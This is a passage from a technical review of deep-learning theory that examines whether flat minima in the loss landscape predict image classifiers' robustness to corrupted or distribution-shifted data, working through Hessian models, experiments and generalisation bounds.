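Blur removes differences between neighbouring pixels, so it lowers the curvature that those differences produce. Extra brightness raises the trace as much as the noise does, but puts the whole increase into one direction. Even in the simplest model, then, more severe corruption can raise or lower curvature, depending on the type of corruption. JPEG compression discards fine detail and may behave more like blur than like noise. Huang and colleagues also report test accuracy for JPEG compression, snow and shot noise, but they measure gradients only under Gaussian noise, for which the linear model predicts higher curvature.

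### Confidence in a classifier

For classification with two classes, the corresponding simple model is logistic regression, which turns w·x into a probability. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The Hessian is then a weighted version of the second-moment matrix:

H = E[p(1 − p)xxᵀ]

Corruption now affects curvature by changing both the pixels and the model's confidence. The table below gives the loss, slope and curvature for one image whose input vector has length 1.

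| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Length of the gradient, 1 − p | Curvature, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

If mild corruption lowers p from 0.99 to 0.7, curvature increases 21-fold, far more than the direct effect of noise in the linear model. If heavier corruption lowers p to 0.01, the model is confidently wrong and its loss is high, but its curvature has returned to its starting value. As images get worse, curvature can therefore rise and then fall, while the loss and slope keep rising.

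Worst-case sharpness rises with the slope of the loss. With rho = 0.05, the worst shift raises the loss by about 0.0005 at p = 0.99 and by about 0.05, a hundred times as much, at p = 0.01, although the curvature is the same at both points. So Huang and colleagues' sharpness curves could keep rising up to severity 5 even if the eigenvalues had begun to fall.

A deep network's Hessian has another term, which depends on how the logits curve as the weights change. This term is multiplied by the prediction error and can be positive or negative, so the loss may still curve strongly where the network is confidently wrong. The fall in p(1 − p) on heavily corrupted images therefore makes low curvature possible but does not guarantee it.

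### How the data shape a deeper network's spectrum

Retraining on corrupted images changes the weights, which the calculations above leave out. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, include this effect for linear networks, whose layers multiply the input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear step between them. They use squared loss and an approximation to the Hessian that becomes more accurate as the loss falls. They also assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance v, and that the layers share the same non-zero singular values. For a network with L layers that fits its labels perfectly, they obtain

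largest eigenvalue = L × v^(1/L) × a^(1 − 1/L)

where a is the share of images that belong to the largest class. With one layer this is just v, as in the linear model.

When networks are retrained on larger inputs, sharpness increases less in deeper networks. If v increases 16-fold, the largest eigenvalue after retraining increases 16-fold with one layer, fourfold with two and twofold with four. A network needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs from larger inputs, and in deeper networks the smaller weights offset part of the increase in curvature. If the weights stay fixed, the eigenvalue increases 16-fold at any depth. Measuring a clean-trained network on noisy images could therefore show a much larger change in sharpness than comparing it with a network trained on noisy images.

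The formula also makes sharpness depend on the mix of classes. With v = 1 and four layers, the largest eigenvalue is 0.71 when ten classes are equally common and 2.38 when one class makes up half the data. A corrupted subset with a different class mix from the clean images could therefore look sharper for reasons unrelated to the corruption. The number of images has no effect in this theory, and in a 2021 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, sharpness increased with the size of the training set, so fewer images do not always mean a sharper surface. Neither result rules out scarcity as an explanation for Huang and colleagues' curves, since the theory requires at least as many images as inputs, and 150 images is far fewer than 3,072 inputs.

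Singh and colleagues tested the formula on subsets of 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets. It held when they started from ordinary random weights, and roughly held for a network with a nonlinear step. It failed on raw images, whose pixels are strongly correlated, because sharpness no longer varied consistently with the class mix. They conclude that the geometry of the inputs strongly influences sharpness, and corruption changes that geometry directly. Another of their results suggests how this change affects sharpness. For a given largest input variance and weight size, the top eigenvalue can vary by a factor of up to L. It was near the bottom of that range for real images and near the top for inputs that vary equally in all directions. Noise moves images towards equal variation and blur moves them away from it, so this result agrees with the linear model on the direction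 of each effect.

### Experiments that disagree

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) plots the loss surface of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 images with increasing Gaussian noise. High noise made the surface flatter but the test loss worse, which goes against Huang and colleagues. The paper studies networks trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, not networks trained on a small number of noisy images.

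The two results may be compatible, because the networks differed in their exposure to noise during training. Huang and colleagues' networks were trained on every severity, and even with ordinary training on their mixture, they classified 78.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly at severity 5 of Gaussian noise. Many of those predictions were probably correct but less confident, and curvature is high for such predictions. A network trained without noise is more likely to make confident errors, where the loss is high and curvature can be low. Testing this explanation would require the distribution of confidence at each severity for both kinds of network. Both findings also rely on plots of the loss surface along a few directions, which can miss the steepest ones.

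There is a similar disagreement in research on adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes chosen to make a network fail. Yao and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs and then on adversarial images for ten more. With the simplest attack, accuracy on attacked images rose from 15.25% to 63.05%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.46% to 71.82%. The 20 largest eigenvalues on the training set became noticeably smaller. Training on damaged images can therefore lead to a flatter surface, although the ten extra epochs or the drop in clean accuracy could also have affected the eigenvalues.

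They also found that the top 20 Hessian eigenvalues were all positive on the full training set, as expected near a minimum. On a single randomly chosen image, however, the gradient was nonzero and there were both positive and negative eigenvalues. A minimum of the average loss therefore need not be a minimum for each image, or for a small group of images, such as those at a rare severity like 5.

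*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019) reports that adversarial training had the opposite effect. In its plots, the network trained on clean images had the smoothest loss surface. Among the adversarially trained networks, the surface was rougher when the attack changed the images' structure more, and the simplest attack produced a particularly sharp and chaotic surface. This pattern resembles Huang and colleagues' ordering by severity, but it comes from comparing plots by eye, whereas Yao and colleagues computed eigenvalues.

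Yao and colleagues also warn against treating flatness in weight space as evidence of robustness to changes in the image. For a linear model with squared loss, curvature with respect to the weights depends on the inputs, while curvature with respect to the inputs depends on the weights, so neither determines the other. In their experiments, though, larger training batches increased both the top eigenvalue and vulnerability to attack. In their small network, increasing the batch size from 16 to 2,048 images cut accuracy on attacked test images from 30.38% to 3.77%. In a deeper network, increasing it from 256 to 2,048 raised the top eigenvalue from 0.62 to 4.30 and cut that accuracy from 38% to 18%.

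Noise and blur inside the network have much the same effects as the linear model predicts for noise and blur in the images. Park and Kim prove that randomness in a network's predictions sharpens the loss surface and that averaging predictions flattens it. In their experiments, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, added fine-grained noise to the internal signals. Layers that blur those signals filtered out much of this noise and reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalues. Because the blur was applied inside the network, these results do not show that blurring the images flattens the loss surface.

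The ranking of networks by flatness can change between training and test images, even when neither set is corrupted. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks trained on CIFAR-100 with random weight changes against networks trained with SAM. One of the randomly perturbed networks had a flatter training surface than all the SAM networks, but two of the SAM networks had flatter test surfaces than it did. A ranking on clean images may therefore not hold on corrupted ones.

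### The missing spectrum

No published study, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to plot the Hessian spectrum of an image classifier against the severity of image corruption. Such a plot would show whether noise raises the few largest eigenvalues or the many small ones, or mainly steepens the slope. Huang and colleagues' curves cannot distinguish these cases.

The closest recent work varies the corruption of labels instead of images. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) studies a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at increasing rates of wrong training labels, with three random seeds. It measures the effective rank of the Fisher matrix, which is roughly the number of directions over which the matrix's total is spread. The Fisher matrix averages the products of individual images' gradients and is closely related to the Hessian. With more wrong labels, the effective rank peaked higher during training,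 then collapsed as the network increasingly fitted those labels. For much of training, gradients were also more spread out among images with wrong labels than among those with correct ones.

The rise and collapse of effective rank suggest that the timing of a measurement can matter, although effective rank describes the spread of a spectrum's eigenvalues, not their size, and a wrong label differs from a noisy photograph. If rare, heavily corrupted images also take longer to fit, a spectrum computed midway through training could differ greatly from one computed at the end, even at the same severity of corruption.

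## The argument that a sharp minimum loses more when the data shift

Even if heavy corruption sharpens the loss surface, a sharp minimum need not do worse on new images. Sharpness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, but at test time only the images change. Any argument that flat minima transfer better has to connect changes in the weights to changes in the images. The oldest such argument does this through the amount of information needed to specify the weights.

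### Flat minima and short descriptions

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where every setting gives a similarly small error and almost the same outputs. A few digits per weight are enough to describe a network at a flat minimum, but a sharp minimum needs many because rounding the weights there greatly increases the error.

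To count the digits, they draw a box around the trained weights, extending a distance Δᵢ on either side of weight i, within which the outputs barely change. Halving Δᵢ costs one more bit, so apart from a constant

bits needed = −(log₂ Δ₁ + log₂ Δ₂ + …)

The size of the box depends on the curvature. If the loss may rise by at most t along a direction with curvature h, then ½hΔ² = t, and Δ = √(2t/h). Raising the curvature from 1 to 100 makes the box ten times narrower in that direction and adds about 3.3 bits.

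According to the minimum description length principle, among models that fit the data equally well, the one that takes the fewest bits to describe should generalise best, because it has less room to store chance details of the training sample. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also give a Bayesian version, in which a flat minimum is a wide peak in the probability distribution over weights and so contains more of the total probability.

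They tested a flat-minimum training method, which searches for large boxes. In one task, networks learned from 200 noisy points to tell which side of a line a point lay on. Because of the noise, no method could get below 9.27% errors. Over ten runs, ordinary training averaged 1.22 percentage points above that limit and the flat-minimum method 0.08. However, the training and test points had the same kind of noise, so this task did not test a shift. Another test came closer, with networks learning from German stock-market data for 1966–1972 and making predictions for 1973–1990. The flat-minimum method did best there too, but there were only 24 training examples.

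The description-length argument is about overfitting, so it gives a reason to expect similar results on new images from the same source. But a network with a very short description could still rely on fine texture that blur removes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also define the box by the change in outputs over all possible inputs, but compute it from the training inputs alone. This is reasonable when test images resemble training images, but rounding the weights may change the outputs little on clean photographs and much more on noisy ones.

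### A test surface moved sideways

Keskar and colleagues gave a more visual argument in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They sketched a training loss with a wide valley and a narrow one, and a test loss of nearly the same shape shifted slightly to one side. At the bottom of the wide training valley, the test loss is only a little higher than the training loss, but at the bottom of the narrow one it is much higher because the valley's sides are steep. They call the sketch conceptual and do not derive it.

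The derivation is short. Suppose the test loss has a minimum at a distance and direction d from the trained weights, and is roughly quadratic around it with Hessian H. The excess, meaning the test loss at the trained weights minus the lowest test loss nearby, is then

excess ≈ ½ dᵀHd

If d is 0.1 along a single direction, the excess is 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and 0.5 when it is 100.

This connects the data shift to the measures of sharpness. If d has length at most ρ, the excess is at most (ρ²/2) times the largest eigenvalue, which is the formula for worst-case sharpness. If d points in a random direction, the excess averages ‖d‖² × trace / (2D) for D weights. The worst case and the average can differ a lot. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss at their sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5% of the space. With curvature 100 in 5% of directions and 1 in the rest, a random displacement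 of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.5 in the worst direction. The argument is therefore much stronger if data shifts tend to move the minimum along the steep directions.

H in this formula is also the Hessian of the test loss. Sharpness measured on training images can stand in for it only if the shift leaves the curvature roughly unchanged, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt this for corrupted images.

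### The large-batch experiment

Keskar and colleagues' evidence came from six networks, each trained with 256 examples per step and again with 10% of the training set per step. They trained until the loss stopped improving and repeated every run from five starting points. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss, when each weight w can change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1).

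| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
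| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

In all six cases the large-batch network reached a sharper minimum and was less accurate on test data. But a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, large batches made the deep network's minimum about 107 times as sharp and lowered its test accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, while they made the shallow network's minimum 25 times as sharp and lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points. If the test loss is a displaced copy of the training loss, the displacement must differ considerably from network to network.

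Batch size also affects more than sharpness. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the accuracy gap to large batches allowing fewer weight updates, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the gap completely. All of these results are for ordinary, uncorrupted test data.

### Shifts that reverse the ranking

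The formula ½dᵀHd favours flat minima because it holds d fixed while the curvature varies. Suppose instead that the shift adds a fixed slope g to the loss. Along a direction with curvature h, measured from the trained weight, the test loss becomes ½hw² + gw. Its minimum is at −g/h, and the excess is

g²/(2h)

Now the flat minimum has the larger excess, because its test minimum moves further.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 100 |
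|---|---|---|
| Excess when the displacement is 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Displacement when the added slope is 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Excess when the added slope is 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The excess measures how much a network could gain by retraining on the shifted data, so it can be large even when the shift does little damage. Adding gw, for example, does not change the loss at the trained weights, because w is zero there. The flat network performs as it did before, but a better setting now exists nearby. The excess equals the damage done by the shift only if the new minimum is as low as the old one, an assumption built into the sketch of two displaced curves.

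Real corruptions can break that condition. For example, suppose a linear model with squared loss fits its clean training data perfectly. Its inputs have mean zero and vary independently along two directions, and it has a weight of 1 along each. The loss has a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second, because the inputs are larger there. The table gives each direction's contribution to the loss under three corruptions.

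| Corruption | Curvature on clean images | Loss at the trained weights | Lowest possible loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast cut by half | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Contrast cut by half | 100 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Blur that erases both signals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blur that erases both signals | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

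Lower contrast fits the picture of a displaced minimum. Halving the inputs moves the best weight from 1 to 2 in both directions, whatever the curvature, and doubling the weights would restore a perfect fit. The loss therefore rises 100 times as much in the sharp direction as in the flat one.

Noise behaves like the added slope. It adds ½w² to the loss in each direction, where w is now the weight itself, so at the trained weights the slope is 1 and the loss rises by 0.5 in both directions. Retraining could recover half of that rise in the flat direction and almost none in the sharp one. Noise therefore fits the displaced picture poorly in this model, which is a problem for Huang and colleagues' argument because they measured gradients under Gaussian noise.

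Blur raises the whole loss surface because it erases information that the labels depend on. The test loss is then the same for all weights, so changing them would not help. The sharp direction still accounts for far more of the added loss than the flat one, but only because the model relied on a larger signal there.

These are directions within one model. Comparing separately trained models is even harder, because a model with larger inputs needs smaller weights to fit the same labels. In models with one weight, a weight of 0.1 at curvature 100 produces outputs of the same size as a weight of 1 at curvature 1. Cutting the contrast then raises the loss of both models by 0.125, and the noise raises the sharper model's loss by 0.005 instead of 0.5.

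Even on an ordinary clean test set, a sharp minimum need not lose more than a flat one. Suppose the labels contain random errors with variance s², and the test set is n more images from the same source. At the weights that are best for the source as a whole, the slope of the test loss along a direction with curvature h has a typical size of s√(h/n). Substituting this for g in g²/(2h) gives an average excess loss of s²/(2n), which doesn't depend on h. Deep networks may behave differently, so the displacement has to be measured.

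### Attempts to measure the displacement

Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) call ½dᵀHd the shift-curvature term in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*. They trained VGG16 and ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10, then continued training each network with very little randomness in the updates until it was close to a minimum of the training loss. They then went back to each network as it was before this extra training and repeated the process on the test images to find a nearby minimum of the test loss. The line between the two minima gives d, and the loss along that line gives the curvature.

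The test loss at the training minimum was about equal to the loss at the test minimum plus the shift-curvature term, which was the larger of the two. Noisier training (a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size) led to lower curvature, a smaller shift-curvature term and a lower test loss. These results are good evidence for the displaced picture on clean data. The agreement is a weaker test of the formula than it seems, because Bradley and colleagues estimated the curvature by fitting a parabola to the test loss along the same line. It mainly confirms that the loss there is roughly parabolic.

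Their results also show that the displacement d is not constant, since it grew with noisier training for VGG16 and shrank for ResNet-10. The shift-curvature term fell in both networks, so for VGG16 the drop in curvature outweighed the longer displacement. The test surface curved more than the training surface for VGG16 and less for ResNet-10, so training sharpness is only a rough substitute for H.

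The displacement in these experiments came from the limited number of images. When Bradley and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 training and test sets and split them again at random, the test loss hardly changed, but it rose when they used fewer images. They also assume that every training minimum has a test minimum nearby, which they justify for large datasets without a distribution shift. Severe corruption could move the minimum far enough for the quadratic approximation to fail. Repeating their procedure with CIFAR-10-C as the test set would show whether it does.

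He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, estimated a displacement without retraining. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, they plotted the training and test loss along one direction through the trained weights, then lowered the test curve until its minimum was level with the training curve's. The largest gap between the curves was then 0.223. Sliding the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the gap to 0.0335, so the two curves had almost the same shape. They found similar matches for other directions, networks and datasets. But lowering the test curve removes any rise in the whole loss surface, and on heavily corrupted images that rise could be most of the loss.

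They also found that valleys are often lopsided. In one direction, at distances between 1.2 and 2.5 from the minimum, the slope was below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the other. In such a valley, a point on the gentler side of the training minimum can have a lower average test loss than the minimum itself. Suppose the training loss rises with slope 1 to the left of the minimum and 0.1 to the right, and the test loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.5 to the left or right with equal probability. At the training minimum, the test loss is either 0.5 or 0.05, an average of 0.275. At a point 0.5 to the right, the training loss is 0.05, but the test loss is either 0 or 0.1, an average of 0.05.

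He and colleagues prove a general version of this and show that averaging the weights over the course of training moves them towards the flat side. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the averaged weights gave 97.48% training accuracy and 80.69% test accuracy. Ordinary training from that point raised training accuracy to 99.12% but lowered test accuracy to 76.56%. For two other networks, test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

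They use the same idea to dispute the usual interpretation of the large-batch experiment. They trained a network with batches of 128, then continued with batches of 32. Test accuracy improved, and there was no barrier in the loss between the two solutions, so they concluded that both lay in one valley and differed only in position. This shows that two solutions can differ in apparent width without being in different valleys, but it does not refute Keskar and colleagues, whose small batch was 256 and who trained their networks separately.

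The proof requires the surface to be equally likely to move left or right. That is plausible for random sampling, but a particular corruption may move the surface the same way every time, as lower contrast does in the linear model. Leaning towards the flat side would then help or hurt depending on the corruption. The shape of the valley also depends on the network. He and colleagues link the asymmetry to batch normalisation, and *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that valleys extend further in directions whose signs agree with those of the trained weights.

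### From corrupted images to changed weights

Huang and colleagues apply the flatness argument to noisy images. They argue that a new noisy image is likely to fall at a point that training did not explore, where the loss is high, and that a flat loss surface is more likely to keep the loss low there. They offer this as intuition, without a derivation. The unexplored points are images, but their method flattens the loss as a function of the weights.

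One exact identity connects the two. If the first layer of a network multiplies an image x by a matrix W, then adding a corruption D to the image has the same effect as changing W:

W(x + D) = (W + WDxᵀ/|x|²)x

This works because xᵀx equals |x|². Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022) show in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization* that this is the smallest weight change with that effect. Its length is |WD|/|x|, and it exists for any fully connected layer if x is that layer's input.

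The difficulty is that the equivalent weight change depends on the image x, so different images can need different changes. Take a layer with one output, weights (1, 1) and no bias term, and two images, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A corruption that adds 0.5 to the second pixel of each image raises both outputs by 0.5. The equivalent weight change is (0.5, 0) for the first image and (−0.5, 0) for the second. No single change works for both, because any change that raises the first output by 0.5 lowers the second by 0.5.

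Sharpness normally measures the effect of one weight change shared by all the images, so it can miss this kind of damage entirely. Suppose the losses on the two images have slopes of 1 and −1 with respect to the first weight. The slopes cancel in the average loss, so the surface looks level for small shared changes, but the image-specific changes raise each loss by about 0.5. Measuring sharpness with a separate worst weight change for each image, as in the formula that Huang and colleagues print, would detect this damage.

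Convolutional networks add another obstacle, because their first layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A 3 × 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights, and in general no change to them can reproduce the effect of the corruption at all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR image. The identity still applies to the final layer, which is usually fully connected, with D as the change in the features that reach it.

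Feng and colleagues use the identity to explain ordinary test error. They pair each test image with the nearest training image of the same class and convert the difference between them into a weight change. The gap between test and training loss is then a sum over directions in weight space. Each term is the product of two factors. The first increases with the sharpness in that direction, and the second is the spread of the weight changes across images, which increases with the size of the weights. A sharp network with small weights can therefore generalise as well as a flat one with large weights. Feng and colleagues drop a term that depends on the average weight change, because the differences between training and test images from one distribution roughly cancel out, but a corruption that darkens every image could make that average large.

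Other work finds the same dependence on the size of the weights. *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) argued that a network that resists noise in its first-layer weights also resists additive noise in its input. But *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) shows that the corresponding bound includes a factor that grows with the first-layer weights and shrinks as the inputs get larger. A flat network with large first-layer weights can therefore still be very sensitive to its input. In the experiments in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018), networks of different sizes had the same decision boundary, and so the same robustness to changes in the input, but the larger ones were more robust to changes in their weights.

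*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) also converts input changes into weight changes, and finds that changes in label near the training examples can add more to the loss than a lack of flatness does. This matters less for synthetic corruption than for new images that merely resemble the old ones, because a corrupted copy keeps the label of the original photograph.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* tries to close the gap between weight changes that differ for each image and a single weight change shared by all images. It proves that every sufficiently small change to an image has a matching weight change inside a ball around the trained weights, and infers that low average loss throughout the ball means low loss on the changed images. This follows if the average loss is exactly zero throughout the ball, because every image then has zero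 loss at every weight setting in the ball. But networks trained with cross-entropy do not reach zero loss, and the average can be low even when a weight change produces a high loss on the one image it is meant to match. For example, the average loss over 50,000 images can be 0.01 even if one image has a loss of 500.

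## Theoretical bounds linking sharpness to error on shifted data

The informal argument for flat minima has a gap, because a single weight change shared by all images generally can't reproduce what a corruption does to each of them. In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) instead group similar images, prove an upper limit on the loss on shifted data, and link one part of that limit to sharpness.

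### Cells of similar loss

The proof starts from algorithmic robustness, which Xu and Mannor defined in 2012. They divide the space of all possible labelled images into K separate cells, and call a trained model (K, ε)-robust if its loss varies by at most ε within each cell, including on images it has never seen. The training set alone is therefore not enough to compute ε.

Call the distribution of the training images the source and the shifted one the target. If the loss never exceeds M, Theorem 3.1 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

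target loss ≤ training loss + M × d + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n)

where n is the number of training images and also the number of target images. The distance d compares how the two samples are spread over the cells. For each cell, take the difference between its share of the training images and its share of the target images, ignoring the sign, and add these up. The result is 0 if all the shares match and 2 if no cell contains both kinds of image.

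To see where d and ε come from, suppose there are two cells, and that within each cell all source images have the same loss and all target images have the same loss.

| Cell | Share of source images | Share of target images | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The average loss is 0.22 on the source and 0.40 on the target. Of the 0.18 increase, 0.12 comes from more images landing in the harder cell and 0.06 from higher losses inside the cells. With M = 1, the theorem replaces the 0.12 with d, which is 0.6, and the 0.06 with ε, which is 0.1. The bound therefore allows an increase of 0.7, about four times the actual increase. The other ε covers the gap between the training loss and the source loss, and the last term covers the error from estimating with finite samples.

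The sampling term in older bounds grows with the model's complexity, which makes these bounds useless for very large networks. The sampling term in Zou and colleagues' bound depends on the number of cells instead.

### The number of cells

With M = 1, 50,000 images and a 5% failure probability, the sampling term is:

| Cells (K) | Sampling term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
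| 10,000 | 1.58 |

Above about 4,000 cells the term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and the bound gives no information.

Using few cells makes ε large. The loss depends on the label, so each cell should contain only one class. With 100 cells, each of CIFAR-10's ten classes has only ten. If one cell contains both a cat image that the network classifies correctly and another that it classifies as a dog with high confidence, ε is close to 1.

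Finer cells reduce ε but make a corruption more likely to move images from one cell to another, and d measures this movement. Suppose fog moves 40% of the images into cells that contain no training images. Then d is 0.8 for every model, however flat its minimum. Zou and colleagues expect a flatter model to tolerate larger cells, so that fewer images cross a boundary. But the sampling term relies on the cells being fixed before anyone saw the data, so one can't redraw them to suit the trained model.

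Zou and colleagues count cells in their experiments by reducing each input to three weighted averages with random positive weights and dividing up the resulting three-dimensional space. On photographs, such an average over thousands of pixels would be close to the overall brightness. Fine noise hardly changes brightness, so d would stay small, but ε would be large because images in the same cell might have little in common besides brightness.

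They compared their bound with an older one on synthetic data in which a misleading feature usually agreed with the label. Their bound was tighter and did not grow with the size of the model. However, with their 500 training points and 1,000 cells, the formula's sampling term is about 5 if M = 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

### From the loss within a cell to sharpness

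The sharpness measure in the second theorem is

κ = ‖w‖² × trace of the Hessian

where w is the vector of trained weights and the Hessian covers only those weights. It comes from relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*. They treat a network as a feature extractor φ followed by a layer w, and change every image's features with the same matrix A. Since

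w(φ + αAφ) = (w + αwA)φ

changing the features in this way has the same effect as one weight change shared by all images. If A is a random rotation, the weight change has length α‖w‖ and a random direction. At a minimum with m features and one output, the loss then rises on average by about α²κ/(2m). This is average sharpness with a radius proportional to the length of the weights.

Multiplying by ‖w‖² fixes the rescaling problem. If w₂ is the final layer in the earlier network with output w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) give κ = 1² × 1 = 1, and the weights (10, 0.1) give κ = 0.1² × 100 = 1. But like adaptive sharpness, κ still falls when a classifier becomes more confident without changing any answers.

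Petzka and colleagues' result applies to test images from the source distribution. It requires that labels stay the same under small changes in the features and that the training images represent the test distribution well. Clean training images may not meet the second requirement when the test images are corrupted.

Zou and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 uses κ to limit ε. It covers a network whose first layer consists of random ReLU units that are never trained, with a trained output layer on top. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the random layer gets wider, the result is

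ε ≤ ½r²(n′κ + (4/3)Lr)

Here r bounds the distance from the highest-loss training image in a cell to the cell's nearest point of minimum loss, and L bounds how quickly the curvature of the loss changes with the image within a cell. The proof expands the loss around that minimum, where the slope is zero, leaving only the curvature with respect to the image. In this network that curvature grows with ‖w‖², while the curvature with respect to the weights depends on the outputs of the random units. Multiplying the trace by ‖w‖² lets κ bound both.

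The factor n′ appears because κ averages over the training set, while ε depends on the worst cell. One image can have up to n times the average curvature, so n′ can be as large as n. With κ = 1, and ignoring the term with L, ε stays below 0.1 only if r is at most 0.45 when n′ = 1, or at most 0.002 when n′ = 50,000. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves a CIFAR image by about 5.5, so it would usually move the image out of a cell of either size.

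The smoothness condition also requires more cells. The slope of the loss with respect to the image jumps wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off, so, strictly, no cell may cross such a boundary. Twenty random units divide the space of CIFAR images into about a million regions. With a million cells and 50,000 images, the sampling term is about 16, and the theorem assumes far more than 20 units.

The theorem holds only with some probability over the choice of random units. For 3,072 inputs with a typical size of 1, Zou and colleagues' formula gives a probability of about 20%. This rises to about 99% if the typical size is 55.

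A more serious problem for corrupted images is that the proof takes ε to be the drop from the highest training loss in a cell to the lowest loss anywhere in it. Suppose the highest training loss is 0.1, the lowest loss is 0, and a corrupted test image in the same cell has a loss of 0.9. The real ε is at least 0.8, but the proof bounds only the drop of 0.1. To cover such images, the theorem would also have to assume that no unseen image in a cell has a much higher loss than the training images there.

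### Ridge regression

Zou and colleagues prove a similar relation for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty β on large weights. A larger β lowers κ but raises the Hessian's trace, because the penalty adds curvature. With a single weight whose best value is 1 and an input variance of 1, raising β from 0 to 1 doubles the curvature from 1 to 2 and halves the weight. So κ falls from 1 to 0.5, although the second minimum is sharper by the plain measure.

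They trained a model on 50 random points whose labels came from a fixed weight vector, then rotated that vector by an angle to create shifted labels. Over ten trials, increasing β from 0 to 2 reduced both κ and the rise in test loss. With β above 4, the model fitted even the unshifted data poorly.

Shrinking the weights would produce this pattern without any special role for flatness. Suppose there is plenty of data, the true weight vector has length 1, and the penalty only shortens the learned vector. The test loss is then:

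| Length of learned vector | Loss with no rotation | Loss at 90° | Loss at 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that always predicts zero has κ = 0, and the rotation does not make it perform worse because it has learned nothing that the rotation could make wrong. The shorter vectors do better at large angles because confident predictions incur a higher loss when the labels are reversed. Unlike noise and blur, the rotation also changes the correct label for each input.

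### Experiments with neural networks

The neural-network experiments are closer to image corruption, although none of them uses a corruption benchmark.

| Dataset | Unfamiliar test data | Networks compared |
|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST: handwritten digits at six angles from 0° to 75° | One angle left out of training | Four training methods, six random seeds each |
| Camelyon17: 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals | One hospital left out | 18 networks trained with ERM |
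| PACS: 9,991 images of seven kinds of object | One of four visual styles left out | 60 ERM networks for each style |

The four methods for the digits were ERM, GroupDRO, Mixup (which trains on blends of pairs of images) and a weight-averaging method called SWAD. Zou and colleagues report that sharper networks were less accurate on the unfamiliar data in all three datasets. They show this in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficients in their discussion.

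The plots for Camelyon17 and PACS use sharpness measured only in the last layer, so they are not evidence about the curvature of the whole network. The ERM networks also differed in training settings, not just random seeds. A poor setting could raise κ and lower accuracy on every kind of test image, and the plots do not separate this effect from a specific weakness under shift. Comparing networks with equal accuracy on source images would separate the two.

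To put different groups on one plot, Zou and colleagues also aligned the sharpness scales of the training methods for the digits and the average performance of the four styles for PACS. The combined trends therefore show differences within a method or style, and give little evidence about whether κ can be used to pick the best method.

### The bound published with SWAD

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, had already proved a bound that applies to any network and uses a version of worst-case sharpness. With a largest possible loss of 1, it is

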